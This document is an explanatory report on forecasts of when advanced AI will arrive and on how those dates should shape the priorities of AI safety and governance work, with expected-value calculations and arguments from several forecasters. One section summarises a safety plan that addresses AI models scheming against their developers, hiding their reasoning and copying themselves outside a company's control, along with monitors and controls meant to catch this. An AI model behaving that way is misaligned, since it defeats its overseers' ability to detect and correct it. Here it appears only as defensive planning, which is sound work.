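# What Multi-Decade AI Timelines Would Mean for Safety and Governance Priorities

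## Forecasts from 2027 to 2050 and why the date matters for planning

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters usually spread their probability over many future years and summarize it by the median, the year by which they think AI is as likely as not to have reached that level. As of late 2026, the medians of people who have studied the question range from 2027 to about 2050.

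The date when advanced AI arrives matters to people who fund, research or govern AI safety, the work of keeping such AI from causing a catastrophe, because they have to choose between projects that take different amounts of time to produce results. A team can write a safety plan for today's AI models in months, but the plan may be out of date in five years. A new field of research can take a decade to produce anything a company or government uses. If advanced AI arrives in the third year of that decade, most of the money will have been wasted.

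### What each forecaster means by arrival

The earliest forecast comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which he wrote with Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best human team in the world without AI. The forecasters also put the probability of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. A report from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, changed their views most. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

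That date has moved later and then partly back. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) built the detailed scenario in *AI 2027* around the year they then thought most likely, though their medians were somewhat later. By January 2026 Kokotajlo had moved to "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In April he moved his median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported hardly any change. The METR report then showed a pace of progress that had a probability of less than 4% under even the group's most aggressive model three months earlier. After reading the same report, the blogger thezvi still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat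 under 50% in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

The philosopher Toby Ord's forecast is in the middle of the range, with a median of 2038 in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if it pursued goals its makers did not want) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He thinks there is an 80% chance that it will arrive in 3 to 100 years. In July 2026, Metaculus, a site that pools its members' forecasts, showed a forecast of October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

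The later dates come from Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, and from two surveys. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, asked thousands of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled answer in 2023 was 2047. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, asked about AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its median expert answered 2050, assuming such AI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the panel's chance of arrival by 2050 is only about 40%, so the median comparable with the other forecasts is later than 2050.

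| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Threshold | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, with Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI replaces all of a company's AI researchers | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Ord | 2026 | AI able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the rate of progress | 2038; 80% interval 3 to 100 years |
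| Erdil | April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | About 2045 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | "Full automation", possibly of physical work too | 2040 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Spring 2026 | AI beats top-tenth professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |

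Some of the spread comes from differences in the third column. Metaculus members expected a "weakly general" system in August 2028, four years before the general one. In the AI Impacts survey, the pooled date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, but 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation, although the first kind could presumably do every job. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives an even chance by 2034 to AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He thinks it about as likely as not that a "diffusion gap" of more than ten years will follow before AI actually does half of them. Either 2034 or a year in the 2040s could therefore be an accurate summary of his timeline.

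Definitions don't account for all of the spread in forecasts, though. In *AI Timelines* (November 2023), Habryka asked Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Their median answers were 4, 40 and 13 years, respectively, so Kokotajlo and Erdil differed tenfold on an identically worded question.

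Erdil and Kokotajlo met again three years later, and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reported a narrower gap between their forecasts. They discussed an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so fast that it soon surpasses every human expert. Erdil put the chance of this happening before 2029 at about 20%, Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%, and they agreed that the difference was not huge. Comparing their medians makes it look larger because the distributions have long tails. Ord reproduces a forecast that Kokotajlo made before the November revision. It peaked in 2028 and had its median in 2030, but still left a 10% chance of arrival after 2050.

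On this evidence, changing the threshold moves a forecaster's date by roughly four to ten years, though the conference authors are an extreme exception. Forecasters answering the same question have disagreed by at least as much. The best threshold to use depends on what is being planned. Ord picks civilisation-wide change because most safety work has to produce results before that point. A ministry preparing for unemployment would care more about when AI actually does the jobs than about when it becomes able to.

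### Why Erdil expects the 2040s

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, with about a 30% chance that this happens within ten. Erdil's first reason is that revenue growth is likely to slow. He estimates that the world pays roughly $20 trillion a year in wages for remote work. The revenue of the chip-maker Nvidia would reach that sum in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially, but he expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since, after inflation. Almost any slowing of that kind would stretch eight years into decades. Second, he doubts that there will be a "software-only singularity", in which AI takes over AI research and speeds itself up without many more chips. He argues that a researcher's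 job is messier than writing code and that progress needs experiments and data as well as thought. He gave about a 10% chance to a tenfold acceleration of this sort within ten years. Third, he expects AI to need, at first, at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. On current price trends, it would take about 20 years before $10 trillion a year could buy ten times the computing power of all human brains. Because he is unsure whether AI will use computing power more or less efficiently than brains do, he takes that point as a reasonable default for when AI work overtakes human work in economic importance.

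AI capabilities and revenues have both risen fast. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters, AI experts and he himself had all underestimated progress over the preceding 18 months.

Each time Erdil has revised his forecast, he has moved the date earlier. In the 2023 dialogue he gave 40 years. About a year and a half later, in a conversation with Barnett that Epoch AI recorded, he gave 30 years for AI able to do any job that could in principle be done remotely, and said that the leading AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he had predicted. His essay from about the same time gives 20 years, or about 2045, for nearly the same thing. By November 2026 his median for "full automation" was 2040. If that phrase includes physical work, his forecast has moved by more than the five years between 2045 and 2040. The ten-year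 difference between his two 2025 answers is also a reason not to treat any figure in the table as accurate to the year.

### The world in 2027, 2035 and 2045

The date AI arrives matters for planning because it affects both how many years there are to prepare and what the world will be like by then. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, describes what the world would probably look like if AI took over all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

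If roughly human-level AI arrives in 2027, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds it first. Governments and most industries outside software have adopted little AI by then. Washington has made no major investment in safety research, and no binding international agreement covers the most powerful systems. Takeoff, the move from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, is fast because better software drives most of it. Ord pictures 2028 in much the same way, with the same president, companies and technologies as now, and he bets on a company that recklessly sets its AI to improving itself. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland told Filan about one version of such a takeoff, from a scenario he helped write, in which going from automated coding to AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task takes about a year.

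By 2035 the cast may have changed. The United States probably still leads, but China has a substantial chance, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. Other companies, or a government project, may have overtaken today's front-runners, perhaps after a slump in which investors lost patience. AI at the 2026 level or better has had almost a decade to spread, so officials and firms are used to it, and its effects on science, propaganda and biological risk have started to show. Ord adds possibilities that a planner in 2026 could easily leave out:

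- American export controls on chips may have backfired by giving China 13 years to build an industry of its own.
- China may have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its largest source of chips.
- Unemployment may have reached double digits, with strong public feeling about AI and a much wider range of regulation open to politicians.
- People who warned of disaster in the 2020s may have lost their credibility, since the disaster did not come.

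Forethought treats China and the United States as about equally likely to lead in 2045. One of the note's two authors put the chance that the United States wins the race at 95% for 2027, 80% for 2035 and 50% for 2045. By 2045, AI would long have been part of ordinary economic life. Safety researchers would have had twenty more years to think and accumulate money, though they may struggle to spend it well if the field is crowded or the important decisions are made in Beijing. Public opinion is the hardest part to predict, because people who have worked with capable AI for two decades might be relaxed about it or bitterly hostile. Ord's point that the world will differ more from today's with every year that passes applies more strongly to 2045 than to 2035.

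Takeoff will probably be slower if AI arrives later, for two reasons given by Forethought. First, AI can speed up its own progress through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. The software feedback loop is the fastest and probably the first that AI will take over, so an intelligence explosion that has not happened by the 2040s is more likely to depend on factories. Second, if progress is difficult enough to hold AI back until 2045, the same difficulty should slow it afterwards. A slower takeoff gives institutions more warning, and may also give them a long period in which AI workers of roughly human ability, still under control, can help with the problem.

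These are educated guesses about a distant decade, and some details will certainly be wrong. Planning depends on the weaker and much safer claim that a project relying on who is president, which company leads or where the chips come from is less valuable the later advanced AI arrives.

### Lead time, leverage and the value of a project

A project's lead time is the number of years between its start and its main effect. Ord estimates about five years for a book, which covers planning it, finding a publisher, writing it, waiting for it to appear, and then a year or more before it changes anything. Earning a doctorate, rising to a senior post in government, or founding a research field can take as long or longer. If transformative AI arrives before the lead time is up, the project does little good.

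Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if AI arrives at a given date, regardless of how probable that date is. People often confuse leverage with probability. Someone may think AI is unlikely to arrive in 2027 and still work on that scenario, because so few others do and a small contribution would do a lot of good. Forethought estimates that leverage peaks at different dates for different problems. It leaves the probability of each date out of these estimates, but advises anyone deciding when to spend resources to consider both leverage and probability.

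The way to consider both for a whole project is to take every date on which AI might arrive and multiply its probability by the good the project would do then:

**V = Σ p(t) × v(t)**

Here *t* is a possible year of arrival, *p(t)* is the probability that AI arrives that year, and *v(t)* is the good the project does if it does, calculated as the project's leverage at that date times the effort put into it. Σ means adding up the results for all years. *v(t)* accounts for lead time because it is close to zero for any year before the project is finished. Ord's book is the simplest case. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within the five years a book needs, so if the book would do equal good at any later date, it keeps about 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline.

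The choice between two projects can depend on the forecast. Suppose AI arrives in either 2028 or 2045, and a funder can pay for only one project. Testing the safeguards on current models does 10 units of good if AI arrives in 2028, but only 2 if it arrives in 2045, when those models are long out of use. A training programme for new researchers takes eight years, so it does no good if AI arrives in 2028 and 8 units if it arrives in 2045. The probability of the early date is either 50%, which is close to Kokotajlo's view in the exchange that Patel reported, or 20%, which is Erdil's.

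| Project | Good done if AI arrives in 2028 | Good done if AI arrives in 2045 | Value with 50% on 2028 | Value with 20% on 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard testing | 10 | 2 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Researcher training | 0 | 8 | 4.0 | 6.4 |

If the probability of 2028 is 50%, testing is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 and training is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4. At 20%, training is worth more. The two projects are worth the same at 37.5%, which is between the two men's estimates, so in this case their disagreement changes which project should get the money.

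Funders who disagree about the date can still choose the same project. If the training programme did 14 units of good in 2045 instead of 8, it would be worth 7 even to the funder who puts 50% on 2028, and both funders would choose it. A large enough payoff at one date, early or late, can outweigh considerable doubt about whether that date is right.

The calculation also shows why a single year is a poor basis for planning. A funder who puts a 20% probability on 2028 has a median of 2045. If she treats that median as certain, she values safeguard testing at 2 units when it is worth 3.6. Ord makes the same point with Kokotajlo's distribution from before the November revision. That distribution gave 28% to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

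The two rows of invented numbers simplify the choices a funder really faces. The tenth grant to a training programme usually does less good than the first. Some work for 2045 has to start now because each stage builds on the one before, while other work can wait until the 2030s without harm. The formula also holds the probabilities fixed, but a successful campaign to slow AI development would change them. Finally, the funder has to choose *p(t)*, whether by trusting one forecaster, averaging several, or adopting the very wide distribution that Ord recommends.

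## The case for preparing first for early arrival

People who prepare first for early arrival think each unit of effort has more effect if AI arrives early, so a 20% chance of AI in 2028 deserves more than 20% of the effort. In April 2026 the AI governance researcher Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, gave four reasons for this view and five against it. He found it hard to weigh them against each other, but thought the case for early dates seemed a bit stronger.

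### Four reasons to favour early dates

Delaney first argues that preparing for early arrival is neglected, which raises the value of each person's work. If AI arrives in 2028, only people who are already in the field or about to join it will have had a chance to help, whereas by 2045 a whole generation of researchers and officials might have. Delaney adds that the world isn't taking a near-term intelligence explosion very seriously, which gives extra influence to those who are. That influence will shrink as governments take the possibility more seriously. The shortage of people is harder to fix, because a student can't become a senior researcher by 2028.

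Early dates are also easier to plan for, because the world will have changed less by then. Someone planning for 2045 may have to deal with a technique nobody has invented yet. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, used the term "nearcasting" for answering strategic questions on the assumption that the key events happen very soon, or in a world much like today's.

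This advantage can disappear quickly, though. In January 2025, *The Game Board has been Flipped* (LintzA, 2025) listed seven developments from the previous few months, including Donald Trump's return to the presidency and the Chinese company DeepSeek's new models, and concluded that together they were enough to make many AI governance strategies obsolete. A plan written in mid-2024 for arrival in 2027 would have needed rewriting within a year.

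Delaney uses "firefighting" to mean focusing on the scenarios where the danger is greatest. This approach appeals to people who think a catastrophe is fairly unlikely overall. If AI will probably go well as long as the world has time to prepare, then most of the ways it could go badly involve AI arriving before the world is ready. Suppose there is a 20% chance of early arrival, which is about the probability Erdil gives to an intelligence explosion before 2029, and that humanity has a 50% chance of surviving early arrival and a 95% chance of surviving late arrival. The probability that AI arrives early and causes a catastrophe is then 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. The probability that it arrives late and causes one is 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%. Early arrival therefore accounts for 71% of the total risk, even though it has only a 20% chance of happening.

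The last reason is option value, the advantage of a choice that leaves other choices open. If a team prepares for 2028 and finds in 2029 that AI is still far off, it has lost a few years but still has time to make a new plan. It can't recover those years if it spends them laying foundations for 2045 and AI arrives in 2028. On this argument, people should do the work for early arrival now and leave the work for late arrival until they know they have time for it. Unlike the firefighting argument, this one doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is, but it does depend on the work for late arrival being able to wait.

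### Planning for the 30th percentile

Delaney tentatively suggests planning for the 30th-percentile date, by which a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. This changes little for people who expect AI soon. Before his November revision, Kokotajlo's 30th percentile was only about a year earlier than his median. Erdil's plans would change much more, because on his April 2025 forecast he would prepare for 2035 instead of 2045.

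Even so, 2035 leaves seven more years to prepare than 2028 does. An eight-year training programme that started in 2027 would finish just in time for 2035, Erdil's 30th percentile. Someone with his forecast who took this advice would lean towards preparing for earlier dates without giving up on long projects.

Delaney acknowledges that planning for a single date is a simplification of weighing every date by its probability. He also thinks people should specialise even if they share the same forecast, with staff at leading AI companies and in key government posts concentrating on very early dates and high-school students on later ones. Forethought similarly finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who know the field well enough to contribute immediately should focus on arrival around 2027. Funders probably have more leverage if AI arrives around 2035, because it is hard to spend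 tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two.

Delaney also gives reasons to prepare for later arrival. Many of those working on AI safety are still junior and will have more influence in ten years. This weighs against the neglectedness argument, because as the field grows and ages, each member becomes more capable as well as less essential. Some work succeeds only after many steps in sequence, as certain international agreements might, or after years of compounding growth, as social movements do. Anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to accept safety regulation also has a reason to aim their work at a later government.

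Delaney also considers that most of the value at stake may lie in the very best futures, which may be easier to reach if people have longer to prepare. He weighs this against the greater chance that China or another autocracy will be leading by then. His remaining reason, "playing to your outs", is a direct argument against firefighting.

### How the chance of survival can reverse the advice

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* takes the phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a player who is probably going to lose should stop trying to limit the damage and play for the few draws that could still win the game. By that reasoning, someone who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed if AI arrives in 2028 should prepare for later arrival dates, at which humanity still has a chance.

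The mathematics behind the idea is the logistic success curve. Effort multiplies the odds of success, so the number of percentage points it adds depends on the starting odds. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this with a start-up building insecure delivery drones. The odds against the project are 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. If the project had started with a 15% chance, it could make sense to look for ways to raise that to 30% or 80%.

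In symbols, if *p* is the probability of success and *x* is the logarithm of the odds in favour, then:

**p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))**

A small push to *x* changes *p* at the rate

**dp/dx = p(1 − p)**

This rate is highest when *p* is 50% and falls towards zero as success becomes hopeless or certain. How much good the same push does therefore depends heavily on how likely survival already is. In the table, the optimist has the survival probabilities from the firefighting example, and the pessimist has much lower ones.

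| | Chance of survival if AI arrives early | Chance of survival if AI arrives late | Effect of a small push, early | Effect of a small push, late | Probability of early arrival needed to favour early work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 5% | 50% | 0.0475 | 0.25 | More than 84% |
| Optimist | 50% | 95% | 0.25 | 0.0475 | More than 16% |

The pessimist's work does about five times as much good if AI arrives late, and the optimist's does about five times as much if it arrives early. The last column combines these effects with the probability of each date. It shows that two people can agree about when AI will arrive and still disagree about which date to work on. The optimist should work on early arrival even if she gives it only a 20% chance, while the pessimist should work on late arrival even if she thinks early arrival is much more likely than not.

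Larger pushes change the ratios but not their direction. Doubling the odds raises a 5% chance to 9.5%, a 50% chance to 67% and a 95% chance to 97.4%.

The calculation assumes that a unit of effort moves the log odds equally far at both dates. If early arrival is as neglected as Delaney thinks, effort might move them further there. For the pessimist, it would have to move them more than five times as far for early work to do as much good as late work, even before accounting for how likely each date is. We can only guess whether neglect could make that much difference. The survival probabilities are also guesses, because nobody has data on how civilisations fare when they build transformative AI. The formula is still useful because it shows that a person's view of the danger can matter more than her timeline.

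Yudkowsky offers doubtful support to people who want to play to their outs. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, understands him to say that humanity is very likely doomed and should maximise its log odds of survival. But in the dialogue from MIRI, a character proposes to assume that her adviser is wrong, because she can't win if he or she is right. The adviser replies that people might get away with this once in a lifetime, because unlikely assumptions add up fast. A pessimist who plans only for late arrival has already made one such assumption. If she also assumes that China will cooperate, that a new president will support regulation and that researchers will find a better way to build AI, and each of the four assumptions has an even chance of being true, she is planning for a world with a probability of about 6%.

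### What people would do if they had two or three years

In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, published a plan for the early arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI that can replace a top researcher at an AI company. He imagined a company that expected to build AGI by 2027 and would follow his plan as long as it caused no more than three months' delay. He assumed no major breakthrough in safety research, no major treaty, and AI with roughly the same basic design as current models.

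Hobbhahn wanted at least two things. The company must prevent anyone from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and prevent the model from copying itself outside the company's control. The first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must also not be scheming (secretly working against its developers while appearing to cooperate) in a way they can't detect or stop. If the company manages both, it can use that AI to do the research that people had no time for. Hobbhahn pictured it doing a hundred years' worth of human safety research in less than one year.

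Most of the urgent work in his plan improves tools that already exist:

- Keep models reasoning in words that people can read and that reflect the real causes of what they do, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary use.
- Run automatic monitors on that reasoning and on the models' actions.
- Develop controls that work even if a model is scheming and hides its reasoning.
- Test models for dangerous abilities and for signs of scheming.
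- Strengthen computer and physical security.

Hobbhahn puts more fundamental research, such as work on understanding what happens inside a model, in a lower tier because he thinks waiting for it is too risky with two or three years left. He called the plan a low-effort first attempt and compared it to giving a car brakes before considering airbags. Some of the plan would be of little use in 2045. Reading a model's reasoning helps only if models still reason in readable words, and Hobbhahn wasn't sure they would even in 2027. Security work should remain more useful, because later companies will also have to protect their models.

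LintzA reached similar conclusions about governance in the same month. Even a 30% chance of arrival within four years, LintzA argued, could be enough to make early arrival a top priority, since preparing for it often takes little away from preparing for later dates. LintzA advised heavily discounting plans that need several years to work. In LintzA's view, taking a job at a leading AI company had become more promising, as had showing the public and right-leaning elites what dangerous AI can do and writing policies that Trump's allies could support. Working with the European Union and Britain had become less promising, as had international agreements not designed with Trump in mind.

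Almost all of this advice would prove poor if AI did not arrive until the 2040s. LintzA hedged slightly by warning the field not to alienate Democrats, who might be back in power before AI arrived.

### Testing a 2022 forecast about governments

The predictability argument would be stronger if people who planned for early arrival in the past had correctly predicted what would happen. Delaney's list of earlier work includes a 2022 comparison by Simeon Campos of the strategies that would suit AGI before and after 2030. The percentages in the first four rows are his confidence in each expectation, and those in the rows of advice are his confidence that a strategy is more promising for that period than for the other.

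| | AGI before 2030 | AGI after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | An organisation that was already trying to in 2022 (85%) | More companies are in the race (90%), some governments join (80%), and China is likelier to lead than before 2030 (85%) |
| Computing power | Supply is still centralised (60%) | There are more suppliers (90%) |
| National policy | It has no strong positive effect (70%) | |
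| Risk | The best strategies have more variable results (75%) | |
| Advice on companies and governments | Promote a security mindset in AI companies (85%), focus on corporate governance (75%), beware of large-scale coordination (80%) | Coordinate with national governments (65%) |
| Advice on recruitment | Target highly motivated young people and senior researchers (80%) | Build the community generally (90%), build a safety community in China (80%) |
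| Advice on publicity | Avoid publicising the risks of AGI (60%) | |

Campos expected little from national policy because governments are slow and advocacy takes years to produce results. Strong action in the United States, such as forcing companies to isolate their most advanced models during training, would need a large shift in public opinion, which he thought would probably take more than seven years.

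The US government moved much faster than that in June 2026. On 12 June, within days of the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reported that any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, would need an approved export licence to use either model. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. The government worried that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed the flaw's severity but complied, and both models went offline worldwide, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI agreed to a similar request to limit the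 first release of its new models to a small group of partners.

The department withdrew its order on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that access would start to return the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Neither side explained what technical changes had led to the reversal, as NDTV Profit noted, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the model became any safer. Critics said the shutdown had mainly given Chinese developers time to catch up.

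Campos was therefore wrong, at least in this case, about how fast a government could act and how much it could make a company do. Officials could use export controls without a slow campaign to win over the public. His narrower claim, that national policy would have no strong *positive* effect before 2030, has held up better. The order restricted who could use two finished models, did nothing about how companies train them, and lasted 18 days. But this is only one order, and laws may do more. Campos thought that the European Union might do something ambitious.

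A planner who took his table as a reason to stay out of Washington would still have been wrong. By mid-2026 the Commerce Department was deciding which models could be sold and to whom, and people who understood the risks could have been useful to it. Delaney's view that US policy work matters on nearly all timelines fits these events better. The advice to avoid publicity also no longer applies. Campos meant it only for a time when governments knew little about AGI, and he worried that warnings might draw them into the race.

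Campos's advice on risk depends on confidence about the date. He advises funders of an important new organisation to accept founders who are good but not ideal, because he expects AGI before 2030 and thinks that leaves too little time to wait a couple of years for better ones. That makes sense for a funder who is nearly sure of early arrival. A funder who gives early arrival a 30% chance also has to weigh the harm a badly led organisation would do in the other 70% of cases.

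### Work that cannot be hurried later

The option-value argument is weakest for projects that nobody can speed up once it becomes clear that AI will arrive late. Delaney makes this exception for community building. Forethought gives other examples of work that takes a long time to produce results and is more valuable if AI arrives later. Someone elected to a state legislature may need a decade or more to reach an influential national office. A strong AI safety community in China would also take years to develop, and would matter most if China were leading by the time AI arrived. Some technical research may also be hard to speed up, though researchers disagree about how much.

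The harm from waiting depends on when AI arrives. The eight-year training programme would finish in 2035 if it started in 2027, but in 2039 if its funder waited until 2031 to be sure that AI wasn't arriving early. If AI arrives in 2045, waiting cuts the graduates' working time before then from ten years to six, which is a real but tolerable loss. If AI arrives in 2038, Ord's median, waiting loses all three years they would have had. Delay does the most damage if AI arrives in the mid-to-late 2030s, which people can easily miss if they think only in terms of early and late arrival.

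Option value also depends on people noticing when to switch, and forecasts don't give a clear signal. Kokotajlo's forecast moved about three years earlier between January and November 2026. A funder who started the training programme because of his January forecast would have been under pressure to cancel it before the year ended. Conversely, if AI keeps looking three years away, people who always do the early work first will never start the rest.

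Even in his plan for 2027, Hobbhahn notes that some of the security a company needs when AI takes over its research could take a few years to develop, so the company would have to start well before it seems necessary to have it in time.

Preparing for early arrival can still help if AI takes longer. Forethought points out that direct work on early arrival builds a research community that could then move on to other problems. This makes the switch easier for technical research than for most other work. A team that has spent four years testing American models has learned a lot about AI safety, but it hasn't built a safety community in China or helped anyone get elected to the Senate.

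## The case for spreading effort across all plausible dates

Toby Ord agrees with Delaney that early arrival deserves somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. But he doesn't think people should wait to prepare for late arrival until they know they have time. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought in March 2026, he argues that nobody knows when transformative AI will come, so the people preparing for it should collectively cover the whole range of plausible dates. He defended this view in July in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Rob Wiblin.

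### Two reasons for a wide forecast

Ord's first reason is that well-informed people still disagree. When two equally knowledgeable experts differ, each is about equally likely to have the better judgment. A forecaster who allows only a narrow range of years therefore has to assume that many of her equals are wrong. Experts also know different things, since economists have studied earlier waves of automation and psychologists have studied the abilities that AI would have to match. Ord doubts that anyone can judge all this expertise well enough to dismiss the people who have it.

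His second reason is that even forecasters known for early dates give wide ranges. Ord told 80,000 Hours that, as of July, Kokotajlo gave AI a 10% chance of arriving within nine months, a 50% chance within four years and a 90% chance within 14. The longest of these periods is about 19 times the shortest, and Kokotajlo's forecast still leaves a 20% chance that AI arrives before nine months or after 14 years. In the AI Impacts survey, the 10% to 90% range runs from about four years to more than a hundred. Ord also cites Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading forecasts, in which every such range was at least 50 years wide.

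Wiblin doubted that the late ends of these ranges deserve so much weight. Kokotajlo's group has spent far more time modelling fast progress than slow progress, so its late dates may be little more than an allowance for being wrong. Scott Alexander makes such an allowance explicitly in Astral Codex Ten, where he gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 75% by 2045. He allows for later dates mainly because he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything". That is a fair reason to give the 2050s some probability, but it gives a planner little idea of what would cause the delay.

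Wiblin also pointed out that the cause of a delay matters. AI might take until 2060 because it is hard to build, or because a war has destroyed civilisation. Ord replied that for many purposes planners should ask when AI will exist, not when companies could have built it without obstacles. If a government ban means there is still no transformative AI in 2035, researchers looking for new ways to align AI with human intentions will still have had the extra years. That reasoning holds for a ban, but a war that destroyed the research field along with the chip factories would give nobody useful time.

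Ord's median of 2038 also depends on his view of the technology. He told 80,000 Hours that AI research involves choosing which ideas to try and inventing new designs, and that he saw little evidence that AI could do this. Recent progress has been fastest in mathematics and programming, where developers can check a model's answers automatically and train it on the correct ones. A model learning to run a café this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. The acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic weakens his argument about research, though faster programming may explain much of that acceleration.

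Some forecasts have moved earlier since Ord wrote. In March, he cited the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as having a wide distribution with a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as well as a person does. By November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expected superintelligence, a higher bar, by 2030. But the experts Kokotajlo and Erdil still gave dates more than a decade apart in the debate Patel hosted three days later.

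### How much a slow project loses

Ord's estimate that a book keeps 80% of its value is one case of a general rule. Let F(T) be the probability that AI arrives within T years. A project that takes T years to have its effect keeps 1 − F(T) of the value it would have with no deadline. To do as much expected good as a one-year project, it must do R times as much good when it finishes in time:

**R = (1 − F(1)) / (1 − F(T))**

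Ord puts F(5) at about 20%. He gives no figure for ten years, but he puts 10% on the first three years and 50% on the first twelve. Straight lines between these points give about 3% for one year and 40% for ten. A ten-year project would then keep about 60% of its value, so to match a one-year project it would have to do 0.97 / 0.60, or 1.6, times as much good.

This is a low bar, partly because it doesn't account for how much work each project takes. Someone who turns down a full-time ten-year project can do ten one-year projects instead, and will have finished seven of them if AI arrives late in the eighth year. The last column of the table gives the bar for that comparison. The rows for Kokotajlo use the forecast Ord described in July, linearly interpolated in the same way.

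| Forecast | Years until the project pays off | Chance that AI arrives first | Good needed to match a single one-year project | Good needed to match one-year projects done back to back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 5 | 20% | 1.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Ord | 10 | 40% | 1.6 times | 13 times |
| Kokotajlo | 5 | 54% | 1.9 times | 7 times |
| Kokotajlo | 10 | 74% | 3.3 times | 19 times |

With no deadline, the figures in the last column would be 5 and 10. The chance that AI arrives first raises the threshold for a ten-year project by about 30% on Ord's forecast and nearly doubles it on Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo has moved his dates earlier since July.

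Ord told 80,000 Hours that it isn't unusual for a slower project or career to do ten times as much good as short-run opportunities. If he means ten times as much as a single year's work, a five-year project passes on both forecasts, but a ten-year project fails on both. If he means ten times as much as everything the person would otherwise have done in that time, both projects pass easily on both forecasts.

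In the Forethought essay, Ord makes a second correction that favours immediate work because he, like Delaney, expects direct work on AI safety and governance to become less neglected. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late, though he doesn't estimate its size. If the correction doubled the value of the one-year project, the simplest bar for a ten-year project would rise from 1.6 to 3.2. The correction matters less when the slow project is also neglected, because founding a research field does the most good before anyone else has done it.

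Allowing for all this, Ord guesses that a person's best option will still be the best about half the time if it takes five to ten years to pay off. He puts the chance that high because people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He accepts that he would regret his choice if AI arrived just before his next book, but he doesn't count that as a reason not to write it.

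### The projects Ord thinks people undervalue

In the Forethought essay, Ord lists slow projects such as founding a research field, an organisation or a movement, writing a book, and doing foundational research. He also lists career steps, such as finishing a doctorate, changing profession or rising to a senior post in government. He thinks people working on transformative AI probably undervalue projects like these that take five years or more.

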